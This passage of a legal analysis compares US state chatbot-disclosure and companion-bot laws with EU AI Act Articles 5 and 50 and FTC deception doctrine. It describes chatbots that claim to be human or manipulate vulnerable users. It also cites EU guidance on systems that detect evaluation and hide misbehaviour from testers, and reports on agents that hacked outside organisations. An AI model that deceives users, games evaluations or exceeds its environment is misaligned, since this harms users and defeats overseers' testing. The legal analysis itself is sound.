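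New Jersey's official synopsis is out of date and still describes a ban on using bots "to deceive person about origin and content of communication". Anyone who relies on it will mistake a labelling mandate for a ban on deceptive purposes. EFF made the opposite mistake when it read California's ban on deceptive purposes as a labelling mandate.

Thongbue Wongbandue lived in New Jersey, and the act was in force when he exchanged messages with the chatbot Big sis Billie. The act probably did not cover their conversation, because the chatbot was apparently not selling anything. A claimant could argue that a free service funded by advertising operates "in connection with" advertisement, but the phrase more naturally describes a conversation that promotes something.

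### Customers who ask and customers who might be misled

Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI to deal with someone in connection with a consumer transaction has a general duty to disclose this if the person asks. The request has to be "clear and unambiguous". "Are you a real person?" would qualify, while "You must get tired of these questions" probably would not. Until somebody asks, the shop's chatbot, Dana, can keep a human name and photograph. After that, the shop's intentions are irrelevant, and it is liable if Dana claims to be human, even against the shop's instructions.

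A stricter rule applies to regulated occupations, meaning those that Utah's Department of Commerce regulates and for which the state requires a licence or certificate. A person who provides such services must prominently disclose the use of generative AI, without waiting for a question, if the interaction is "high-risk". That category includes:

- collecting sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data
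- giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, including financial, legal, medical or mental-health advice

The practitioner must make the disclosure aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one begins. A therapist who lets a chatbot counsel patients must tell them at once that it is a chatbot. Because the duty falls on the individual practitioner, a companion app with no licensed staff can discuss the same problems and, at most, has to answer truthfully when a user asks what it is.

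Utah also has a safe harbour that bars state enforcement over a missing disclosure if the AI system clearly identifies itself as artificial at the outset and "throughout the interaction". The second condition makes the safe harbour harder to satisfy than New Jersey's rule, and a chatbot that claims halfway through to be human would probably not meet it. The safe harbour does not excuse lies about other matters. Another section of the chapter bars a company from defending itself under the state's consumer-protection statutes by arguing that generative AI made the illegal statement. The Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the company to give up money it received.

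Maine's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (Maine Legislature, 2025) forbids anyone from using a chatbot or any other computer technology to do business with consumers in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer receives a clear and conspicuous notice. The state enacted the rule through LD 1727, *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Maine Legislature, 2025).

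Maine's law applies in a particular setting and tests a chatbot's potential effect on customers, so the state doesn't have to show that any actual customer believed the chatbot. A breach also violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act. The law doesn't specify when the notice must appear, so a dispute about a label that scrolled away would depend on whether the label was conspicuous.

The three rules give different answers even in ordinary cases. Dana has no label in any of the rows below except the fourth.

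| Case | New Jersey | Utah | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana has a human name and photograph, and nobody asks about them | breach | no breach | probably a breach |
| Dana is plainly a machine, and nobody asks | breach, unless its appearance counts as disclosure | no breach | no breach |
| A customer asks whether Dana is human, and Dana says yes | breach | breach | breach |
| A clearly labelled Dana lies about the boots | no breach | no breach | no breach |
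| An unlabelled bot asks people to vote for a candidate | breach | no breach | no breach |

A scripted bot, which chooses its replies from a fixed list, would fall outside Utah's rule in every row, because the state's definition of generative AI covers only systems with "non-scripted outputs". New Jersey's and Maine's definitions include scripted bots.

### Companion chatbots as a setting

None of these rules clearly covers a free conversation in which nobody is selling anything. Newer statutes define the setting by the type of product, so a conversation is enough for them to apply. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list those of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode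 Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

Most of the twelve cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and keep up a relationship over several conversations, but five extend to any bot that simulates human conversation. The company's intentions count for little even in deciding which products are covered. *The Rest of the West*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the California and Washington definitions depend on what a system can do. A tutoring or coaching bot may therefore be covered if it can sustain a humanlike relationship, whatever its maker intended. Oregon's definition depends on what the system does in practice, such as remembering users between sessions and starting emotional conversations.

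| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice to users in general | if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | at the start and at least every three hours |
| Repeated notice to minors | every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | every hour |
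| When the rules for minors apply | the operator actually knows the user's age | the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | the operator actually knows, or the product is directed to children |
| Private lawsuits | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages | through the state's Consumer Protection Act, with no fixed sum |

Tobey and colleagues write that all twelve laws require providers to disclose that users are talking to an AI system, but in California and Oregon the general duty arises only if a reasonable person would be fooled. This condition spares companies from labelling chatbots that are obviously AI. It also makes the duty depend on what an ordinary user would believe, though the people most likely to be fooled are often not ordinary users. A company could argue that no reasonable person would mistake a character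 with "AI" under its name for a woman waiting in New York, but Wongbandue, who had been having bouts of confusion, apparently did.

Operators cannot make that argument under Washington's law, which requires the notice however artificial the chatbot seems. The law also requires safeguards that stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Tobey and colleagues consider it the broadest of the twelve laws on this point because it protects users of every age, while several other states bar such claims only in conversations with minors. In Washington, an operator could not answer a complaint that its chatbot had typed "I'm REAL" by pointing to an AI label.

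Washington's prohibition is close to a conduct ban on identity deception by companion chatbots, because it isn't limited to listed purposes. It covers the lonely man's late-night conversation if the app counts as a companion chatbot. But Tobey and colleagues describe it as covering chatbots that "expressly" represent themselves as human, so a chatbot that only uses a human name and invents a childhood might not violate it.

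The companion laws mostly do not regulate deceptive content, but several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals. At least eight other state laws do the same for products designed or presented as mental-health services. Colorado's law also covers other health professionals, lawyers and dietitians. An operator there could be in breach if its labelled chatbot claims to be a qualified dietitian. That clause would not apply to a chatbot that invents a cure for diabetes without mentioning any credentials.

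### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado's governor signed the state's chatbot act on 29 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act covers systems that are open to the general public and primarily simulate human conversation. Operators' duties begin on 1 January 2027, and annual reporting follows in July, as FPF explains in comments to the state.

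The attorney general's staff have been writing rules to fill in the details. Their August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an operator to tell adult users that the service is artificial at three points:

- at the start of the first interaction each day
- at least every three hours in a continuous interaction, unless a notice stays visible throughout
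- whenever a user asks

Under Colorado's draft, a persistent notice would have to be visible without scrolling, in type no smaller than the largest text on the screen. A label like Big sis Billie's would fail both requirements. The draft also addresses a problem FPF found in California's law, which leaves unclear whether a short pause ends a "continuing" interaction and restarts the clock. In Colorado, an interaction would continue through temporary pauses and could span several threads or chatbot characters.

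One provision of the act still requires intent. Operators may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals "with the intent to encourage increased engagement". Under the draft, officials could consider whether the rewards lengthen sessions or bring children back more often. Such evidence could help prove intent, which the act would still require.

The department issued an interim revision on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, with final rules still to come. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The department had said in a cover letter that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that this statement would not bind anyone, and asked the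 department either to delay the duties or to write the policy into the rules. Writing it into the rules would make intent matter again in deciding which violations the state pursues, though unintentional breaches would still be unlawful.

### Exceptions for business

All the companion laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions. These exemptions keep laws about emotional relationships from covering parcel-tracking software, but they also exclude many bots that pose as human. SB 243, for example, exempts customer-service tools. If Dana qualifies, the shop has no duty under SB 243 to reveal that Dana is artificial. California's older bot law still applies, but the truthful Dana can probably pose as a human shop assistant without violating it, because nobody is lying about the boots.

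An exception's breadth depends on whether it is based on the job a bot was given or on everything the bot can do. Colorado's draft rules would treat answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment as a "narrow and discrete topic". They would include menu-based and rule-based bots only if those bots cannot produce sexually explicit content or hold a conversation about suicide. New York's 2026 law on minors exempts customer-service bots only if they cannot respond on other topics. A shop would lose that exemption if it built its customer-service bot, Dana, on a general-purpose model and left it free to discuss homework or breakups.

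The laws leave a clearer gap in workplaces. Suppose an employer gives its staff an internal chatbot that poses as a sympathetic colleague in personnel, and a worker confides in it about an illness. New Jersey's law does not apply because nothing is for sale and there is no election, nor does Maine's, because the worker is not dealing with the employer as a consumer. Colorado's draft excludes internal systems that only staff can use, and New York's law on minors exempts systems that a business uses internally.

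### Protections that stop at eighteen

Many of the strongest duties in the companion laws apply only when the user is a minor. Washington's law restricts chatbot messages that discourage breaks, praise children excessively or urge them to return for emotional support. Oregon's prohibits output that simulates emotional dependence. These provisions give no equivalent protection to adults who receive the same messages. Connecticut's test, which depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of, also protects only minors.

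States have continued to pass such laws. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law under which chatbot developers must evaluate how their products could harm children, explain what they have done to prevent it and let an independent auditor check their work (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). On 28 October New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a more direct ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

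The New York law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines twelve unsafe features. They include output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, flattery, encouragement to keep conversations secret, and the use of personal information that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier. Another is being "deceptive as to minors" about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature. The law defines that phrase in terms of a "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. The definition requires neither intent nor an actual victim, and it is easier to meet than a reasonable-person test because an output can be deceptive even if a sensible teenager would see through it.

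The law covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, and a label is not a defence. Under the provisions on remedies, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

An operator may provide the listed features to a user only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has checked the user's age by an approved method. Having users tick a box to say they are over eighteen is not enough. Read literally, the ban therefore also protects adults whose age the operator has never checked. If the lonely man lives in New York and his app skips the check, the chatbot is not allowed to tell him that it is human. Once the app has established that he is an adult, this law no longer prohibits the lie. New York's older companion law still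 entitles him to a notice at the start and every three hours, but the chatbot can contradict the notice in between.

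## The EU ban on manipulation by objective or effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if these have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban is not limited to listed purposes, commercial settings or particular age groups. On the European Commission's reading, a company can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. But the ban applies only if the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it does not cover many of the lies that chatbots tell.

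### Four conditions

The European Commission's guidelines divide the clause into four conditions, and a regulator has to establish all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
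- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The first condition is usually easy to meet. Supplying a system free of charge counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, so the ban covers the free version of a companion app as well as the premium one. A deployer's misuse counts even if the provider's contract forbade it. An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 5. Research and testing before release are exempt, so a laboratory can study manipulative techniques, but the exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions.

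Subliminal techniques are stimuli that people cannot consciously notice, such as images that flash past too quickly or speech hidden under other sounds. The ban can also apply to other techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which could include persistent nagging.

For the third condition, the European Commission borrows from EU consumer law and asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group the system targets. If the manipulation is personalised or affects a vulnerable group, authorities can instead consider its effect on a particular person. The choice between an average and a particular person could have decided Thongbue Wongbandue's case if he had lived in Europe. An average adult might have noticed the letters "AI" under Big sis Billie's name, but a regulator could have considered what the chatbot could make a confused man believe. The regulator doesn't need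 to show that the technique has already changed anyone's behaviour, as long as there is sufficient indication that it can.

### From "in order to" to "or the effect of"

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal was much closer to a purpose-limited ban. It covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to materially distort" a person's behaviour, and only if the harm was physical or psychological. Because "in order to" describes an aim, a regulator would have had to show what somebody was trying to achieve.

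Critics attacked the proposal from opposite sides. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis by a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, concluded that the ban reached only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". Grady (2022), in *EU’s AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that the ban rested on unfounded fears of mind control, was unnecessary because other laws already gave enough protection, and would hold back legitimate uses of AI. The two criticisms are compatible, since a ban on hidden messages could be needless and also miss the real problem. A companion chatbot that works out which users are lonely, and what each of them wants to hear, can manipulate them in plain conversation.

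The wording had changed by the spring of 2023, when the law firm behind Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) set out a new draft.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | Draft, spring 2023 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | subliminal | subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | the same |
| Link to behaviour | "in order to" distort it | "with the objective to or the effect of" distorting it | "with the objective, or the effect of" distorting it |
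| Effect on decisions | not mentioned | impairs an informed decision and changes the outcome | the same |
| Harm | physical or psychological | significant harm of any kind | the same |
| Likelihood of harm | caused or likely | caused or likely | caused or reasonably likely |

Algolia's *AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement, has the same phrase about objective and effect as the spring draft, so the EU institutions kept the effect test in their negotiations.

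The redraft widened the ban to cover deception, financial harm and unintended effects, but it also raised the threshold for harm. Under the 2021 proposal, any degree of physical or psychological harm would have been enough. The final act requires significant harm and proof that the technique impaired an informed decision. A chatbot that used subliminal techniques to frighten users, causing them to sleep badly for a few nights, would therefore have been easier to ban under the proposal.

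The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the additions followed amendments from the European Parliament, which sought to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. These amendments explain the longer list of techniques better than they explain the move from aim to effect. That move plausibly served to match the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading sales methods, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect a consumer's decision. Another plausible reason is that an aim is hard to prove when the technique emerges from training and nobody wrote it down.

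### What "purposefully" governs

Even with the effect test, the ban still refers to purpose, because it covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This phrase can be read two ways. If "purposefully" modifies both adjectives, a regulator has to show that the deception was purposeful. If it modifies only "manipulative", a deceptive technique is enough, even if it was not purposeful.

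The European Commission takes the second view but does not argue for it. Its guidelines list three alternatives (subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques and deceptive techniques) and leave "purposefully" out of the third. This view has some merit, because manipulation is hard to tell apart from ordinary influence and a drafter might well want an extra word to narrow it, while false information is easier to recognise.

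A company facing a fine could reasonably argue that "purposefully" applies to "deceptive" as well as "manipulative". Most readers would read it that way, as they would read "deliberately" in "deliberately false or misleading statements". The effect test would still matter under that reading. Suppose a company gives its companion chatbot a false human biography because it thinks users will enjoy the pretence, and some users then give up their jobs to be with a woman who does not exist. The company chose the deceptive technique on purpose but did not aim at the decisions that followed, so the ban would need the words "or the effect of" to cover the case.

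The dispute matters less if "purposefully" does not refer to a human state of mind. The European Commission's definition of manipulative techniques includes those that "objectively aim" to undermine people's autonomy. The Commission accepts that a system can learn such techniques from training data full of manipulation, or from human feedback that rewards manipulative answers, even if the provider never wanted them. Under that definition, a court could apply "purposefully" to deception as well and still find that a chatbot that had learned to pose as human was using a purposeful technique. The word would exclude the chatbot only if the court both applied it to deception and took it to mean human intention.

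That outcome is possible. The guidelines are not binding, as *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also points out. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively, and it would compare the language versions, which have equal force.

### Objectives that belong to the system

The European Commission also interprets "objective" broadly. The objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer, or the system itself, because the act's definition of an AI system allows for implicit objectives. The Commission's guidelines distinguish this objective from the "intended purpose" that a provider declares in its instructions and marketing, so a company cannot defend itself by pointing out that its documents never mention a manipulative feature.

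Deploying a system to impersonate someone can itself show the objective, if the impersonation works. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to scam people by posing as a friend or relative. It is less clear whether an invented person such as Big sis Billie also counts. In both cases, the people deceived cannot make an informed decision about whom they are dealing with, which is the reason the Commission gives.

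A system's effect is enough for the ban to apply, even if no objective can be found. The European Commission describes intent as sufficient but not necessary. The ban can therefore cover deception that a system learned in training, which researchers have reproduced in experiments.

In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that the ban may also cover a system that learns to recognise when people are evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards, if significant harm is reasonably likely. The testers would be deceived into approving a system they would otherwise have rejected, and its later users would be harmed. The clause allows for this because the harm may fall on "another person". A purpose-limited ban like California's would not cover the system, because it is neither selling the testers anything nor asking for their votes.

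### The well-being chatbot

The guidelines' fullest example of an unintended effect is a well-being chatbot. Its provider wants it to help people live healthily by recommending physical and psychological exercises. Instead, it exploits individual users' weaknesses and pushes some of them into dangerous habits, such as intense sport without rest or water. The European Commission concludes that the ban would apply even though the provider might not have intended the behaviour or the harm.

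The first condition is met as soon as the provider offers the app in the EU.

The second is the hardest to assess, because the example does not describe what the chatbot says. One piece of bad advice would look more like a hallucination than a technique. Exploiting vulnerabilities suggests a pattern. For instance, the chatbot might have learned that users who feel ashamed of their bodies do whatever it tells them, and so keep making them ashamed. That would be manipulative even if everything it said about exercise were true.

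Under the third condition, the provider's good intentions are not a defence. A regulator would ask whether the chatbot can make users do things they would not otherwise do, and whether shame has appreciably impaired their ability to weigh the risks. The Commission considers it enough that certain users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice.

The fourth condition is met because the likely results include heart attacks. Nobody has to have had one yet.

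In its conclusion, the European Commission adds that the provider "has not taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures", a fact that the four conditions do not mention. The same heart attack might fall outside the ban if the provider had capped the amount of exercise, tested the chatbot on anxious users and corrected the fault when it appeared. In either case, Texas's section 552.052 would not apply because nobody aimed to make users harm themselves, and California's bot law would not apply because the false or harmful advice was not meant to sell anything.

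### Harm that is not significant enough

In its guidelines, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret all the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly, since violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. It also says that the act's aim of "a high level of protection" calls for a comprehensive approach to harm, including indirect and systemic effects. Complainants will cite this second statement when a company under investigation relies on the first.

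The act does not define significant harm. The guidelines name several factors to consider:

- how severe the harm is, including any combination of different kinds of harm
- the context, and the cumulative effect of repeated acts
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts, and whether it is reversible

Death, serious injury and the destruction of property count as significant harm. Bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not, though they may if the victims are children or if other harms accompany them. Psychological harm can build up slowly and is harder to measure, so authorities have to judge it case by case.

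The European Commission takes into account how many people are affected, but it also insists that the effects on individuals always be material and significant. If Dana, the shop's chatbot, deceives a hundred thousand customers into buying leaky boots, the shop makes a great deal of money, but the ban probably does not apply because each customer suffers little harm. It would be more likely to apply to a chatbot that talked ten pensioners out of their savings.

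Two examples in the guidelines show where the line might fall for companion chatbots. In the first, an app imitates human speech and emotion, makes its users dependent on it and encourages behaviour resembling addiction, with possible consequences that include suicide. The European Commission treats this as potentially significant harm. The second app is allowed. Its humanlike design makes it more appealing and keeps users engaged, but it does not otherwise manipulate them in a way that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The lonely man who stays up one night talking to a chatbot that has told him it is human is at first closer to the second example. If he keeps doing so for a year, loses his job and stops seeing his family, his case starts to resemble the first, even though the chatbot's original lie is the same.

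### Safeguards, foreseeability and a return of fault

In deciding whether harm is "reasonably likely", the European Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. The steps it recommends include explaining what the system can and cannot do, giving users control over it, obeying other relevant laws and following industry standards. Harm that results from outside factors does not count if the company could neither foresee nor control them. For example, a provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life unrelated to the chatbot.

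Under this reading, the ban requires a kind of fault, though not intent. The fault resembles negligence under the Model Penal Code, but it need not involve a gross departure from proper conduct. The manager described earlier who never thought to ask the chatbot what it was before releasing it could be liable in the EU if significant harm was likely. A manager who had tested it properly would have a good chance of avoiding liability.

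It is debatable whether the text supports the Commission's reading. Some systems remain likely to cause harm even after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Article 5(1)(a) does not mention safeguards, so read literally it would ban these systems. The Commission's reading is more lenient toward careful companies and gives them a reason to test their products, but it also lets a company under investigation defend the quality of its precautions after it has lost the argument about effects.

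The European Commission does not regard merely incidental manipulation as a purposeful technique if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It takes a similar view of hallucinations. To tell whether a chatbot's errors are accidental or learned, a regulator would probably need to run the chatbot many times and check whether false statements are more common when they keep users talking.

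### Persuasion and beneficial manipulation

The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, and consent is important in identifying it. A language-learning app can use subliminal techniques if users are openly told and freely agree. Doctors and therapists can use AI-enabled subliminal techniques in treatment if they follow medical standards and obtain explicit consent. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and personalised advertising is allowed if it does not use the prohibited techniques. Compliance with data-protection law makes a practice more likely, though not certain, to count as persuasion.

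In one of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, and some of them suffer stress and discomfort as they quit. The Commission finds no likely significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The chatbot's good aim therefore affects how the harm is assessed, though it does not make the technique acceptable. A company whose chatbot poses as human to comfort isolated people could try the same argument, but would have to show that the comfort outweighed any harm the pretence did them.

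### Exploiting vulnerable people

A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It has the same test of objective or effect and the same threshold of significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since the people it protects may already have a reduced capacity to make one. A toy that praises a child for climbing higher and higher furniture could violate the ban without deceiving the child.

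The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is closed. The European Commission gives extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority and migration status as examples of a specific social or economic situation. It expressly excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. The lonely man must therefore rely on Article 5(1)(a), which has extra conditions. Wongbandue would have had a better claim under Article 5(1)(b), given his age and the after-effects of his stroke, if a regulator could show that the chatbot had exploited them.

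It may be hard to prove that a system "exploits" people. An app does not exploit disabled people simply because it is hard for them to use, and a system does not automatically exploit poor people because its biased training data happens to disadvantage them. But the European Commission would treat a company as exploiting them if the company knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against them and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and failed to correct it. Deliberate targeting is another way to prove exploitation.

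### Article 50 and the duty to disclose

Most identity deception that causes no serious harm falls under Article 50, which imposes duties of disclosure whatever anyone's purpose is. It has applied since 2 August 2026. As PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* sets out, the duties fall on different companies:

- Providers must inform people that they are interacting with an AI system.
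- Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content.
- Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to deepfakes or to AI-generated publications on matters of public interest.
- Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

The European Commission issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

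The first duty closes several gaps in the American laws. It applies to the truthful Dana, who can probably pose as human under California's bot law, and to the free companion app, which New Jersey's law does not clearly reach. It also applies to the employer's internal chatbot that poses as a sympathetic colleague, because the duty does not require a sale or a consumer. The duty does not apply where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that the system is artificial. A company can therefore still argue, as it could in California or Oregon, that no sensible person would have been fooled.

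The marking duty is meant to help software detect AI output and does little for someone reading a chat. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had to comply at once.

An AI system that meets the disclosure rules in Article 50 can still break Article 5. The European Commission considers that a visible label reduces the risk of deception, but that a labelled chatbot or deepfake may still distort people's behaviour enough for the ban to apply. A clearly labelled chatbot that persuades diabetics to stop taking insulin could therefore break Article 5(1)(a), whereas a label gives complete protection under California's section 17941. Leaving a deepfake unlabelled can also count as a deceptive technique, so one omission may break both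 articles. The omission would break Article 5 only if it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

### Fines and enforcers

Breaking Article 5 carries the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000. For breaches of the marking duty in Article 50, the figures are €15 million and 3 per cent.

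National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case crosses borders, the authority has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the system is a prohibited practice. The negotiators of the 2026 amendments also agreed to give the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Many of the best-known chatbots fit one of those descriptions.

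The ban began to apply on 2 February 2025, but no one could enforce it in this way for another eighteen months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the prohibitions, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the enforcement rules apply. When the Commission completed the review in May 2026, member states were still choosing their authorities, nine months after the deadline.

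Most member states that took part in the review saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, largely because nobody yet had practical experience of it. Of the 547 responses to the European Commission's public consultation, slightly more than a tenth asked for further bans, including on voice clones in consumer apps and AI-generated personas in political messaging. The Commission concluded that these practices did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. A political persona that poses as a concerned neighbour is close to what California's legislators had in mind in 2018, but in the EU, Article 5 bans it only if it meets all four conditions, although Article 50 and other laws may apply.

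The European Commission's review is more cautious about companion chatbots and addictive design. The Commission judged that Article 5 already covers the most harmful instances of addictive design and potentially covers the most harmful self-help chatbots. It promised to monitor both areas and collect more evidence.

By mid-October 2026 the authorities had begun to use the act, but against conduct other than manipulation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the act covers models that escape a testing environment. If this was the first time the rules were tested, the ban on manipulation by effect in Article 5(1)(a) was still untested.

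### Two new bans with a divided test

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It left the ban on manipulation unchanged and added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the guidelines of February 2025 do not cover them.

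The way the two bans divide responsibility is relevant to any law that has to choose between purpose and effect, although neither ban concerns deception as such. Under the new text, which Jarovsky quotes, a provider breaks them if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material, or if generating it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A deployer breaks them only by using the system "for the purpose of" generating the material.

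According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, a deployer does not break the ban if it uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work or if its system produces a forbidden image by accident. The provider is responsible for the missing safeguards. Article 5(1)(a), by contrast, applies the same test of objective or effect to providers and deployers, although the Commission expects each to take precautions suited to its role.

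Under the divided test, the company that trained a chatbot's model would be liable for the chatbot's claim to be human if the claim was foreseeable, easy to reproduce and left unchecked. A shop that bought the chatbot in good faith would be liable only if its purpose in using the chatbot was to pass it off as a person.

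## General consumer-protection law as a backstop

Richard Schwartz doubted that California's bot law would add much to the ordinary duty not to defraud. The same point can be used to defend narrow drafting: if general law already forbids deception, a bot law limited to sales and votes leaves few people unprotected. This argument is fairly strong when a business deceives its customers. It fails for most deception by people who aren't selling anything, and for votes, because consumer-protection law does not cover politics.

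### The American test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general can enforce. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) explained that a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers, whether or not it has misled any.
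- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product or service.

Section 5 of the FTC Act applies regardless of a company's state of mind. The FTC wrote in its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) that the Act "does not include a mens rea requirement", so no particular mental state is required. A shop that in good faith repeats a supplier's false claim about its boots does not violate California's bot law but can violate section 5.

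Intent still makes a case easier to prove, because the FTC infers that an implied claim is material if evidence shows that the seller meant to make it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material regardless of intent, so it can rely on that presumption if Dana tells a customer that it is a real person. If Dana only has a human name and photograph, the FTC might need a survey showing that customers care. It would not have to show that they have good reason to care, because it takes consumers' preferences as given.

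Section 5 may therefore cover even the truthful Dana. The FTC's policy statement treats misleading "door openers" as deceptive even if the customer learns the truth before buying. In one case, encyclopaedia salespeople had misrepresented why they were calling. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* also helps the claimant. A television advertisement appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper, but it used a mock-up because real sandpaper would have looked like coloured paper on screen. The court agreed with the FTC that hiding the substitution was deceptive, even though the cream could soften sandpaper, albeit more slowly than the advertisement suggested. The analogy with Dana is imperfect because Colgate offered the demonstration as proof of its claim about the product, while Dana's supposed humanity isn't evidence about the boots.

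Disclosure is not a defence either. A label is one part of the overall impression, and the FTC's statement warns that fine print may not correct a misleading message. One car dealer's contracts stated that credit insurance was optional, but its salespeople talked some customers into ignoring the warning. The FTC rejected the dealer's reliance on the contracts. A chatbot that types "I'm REAL" below an AI label undermines the label in much the same way.

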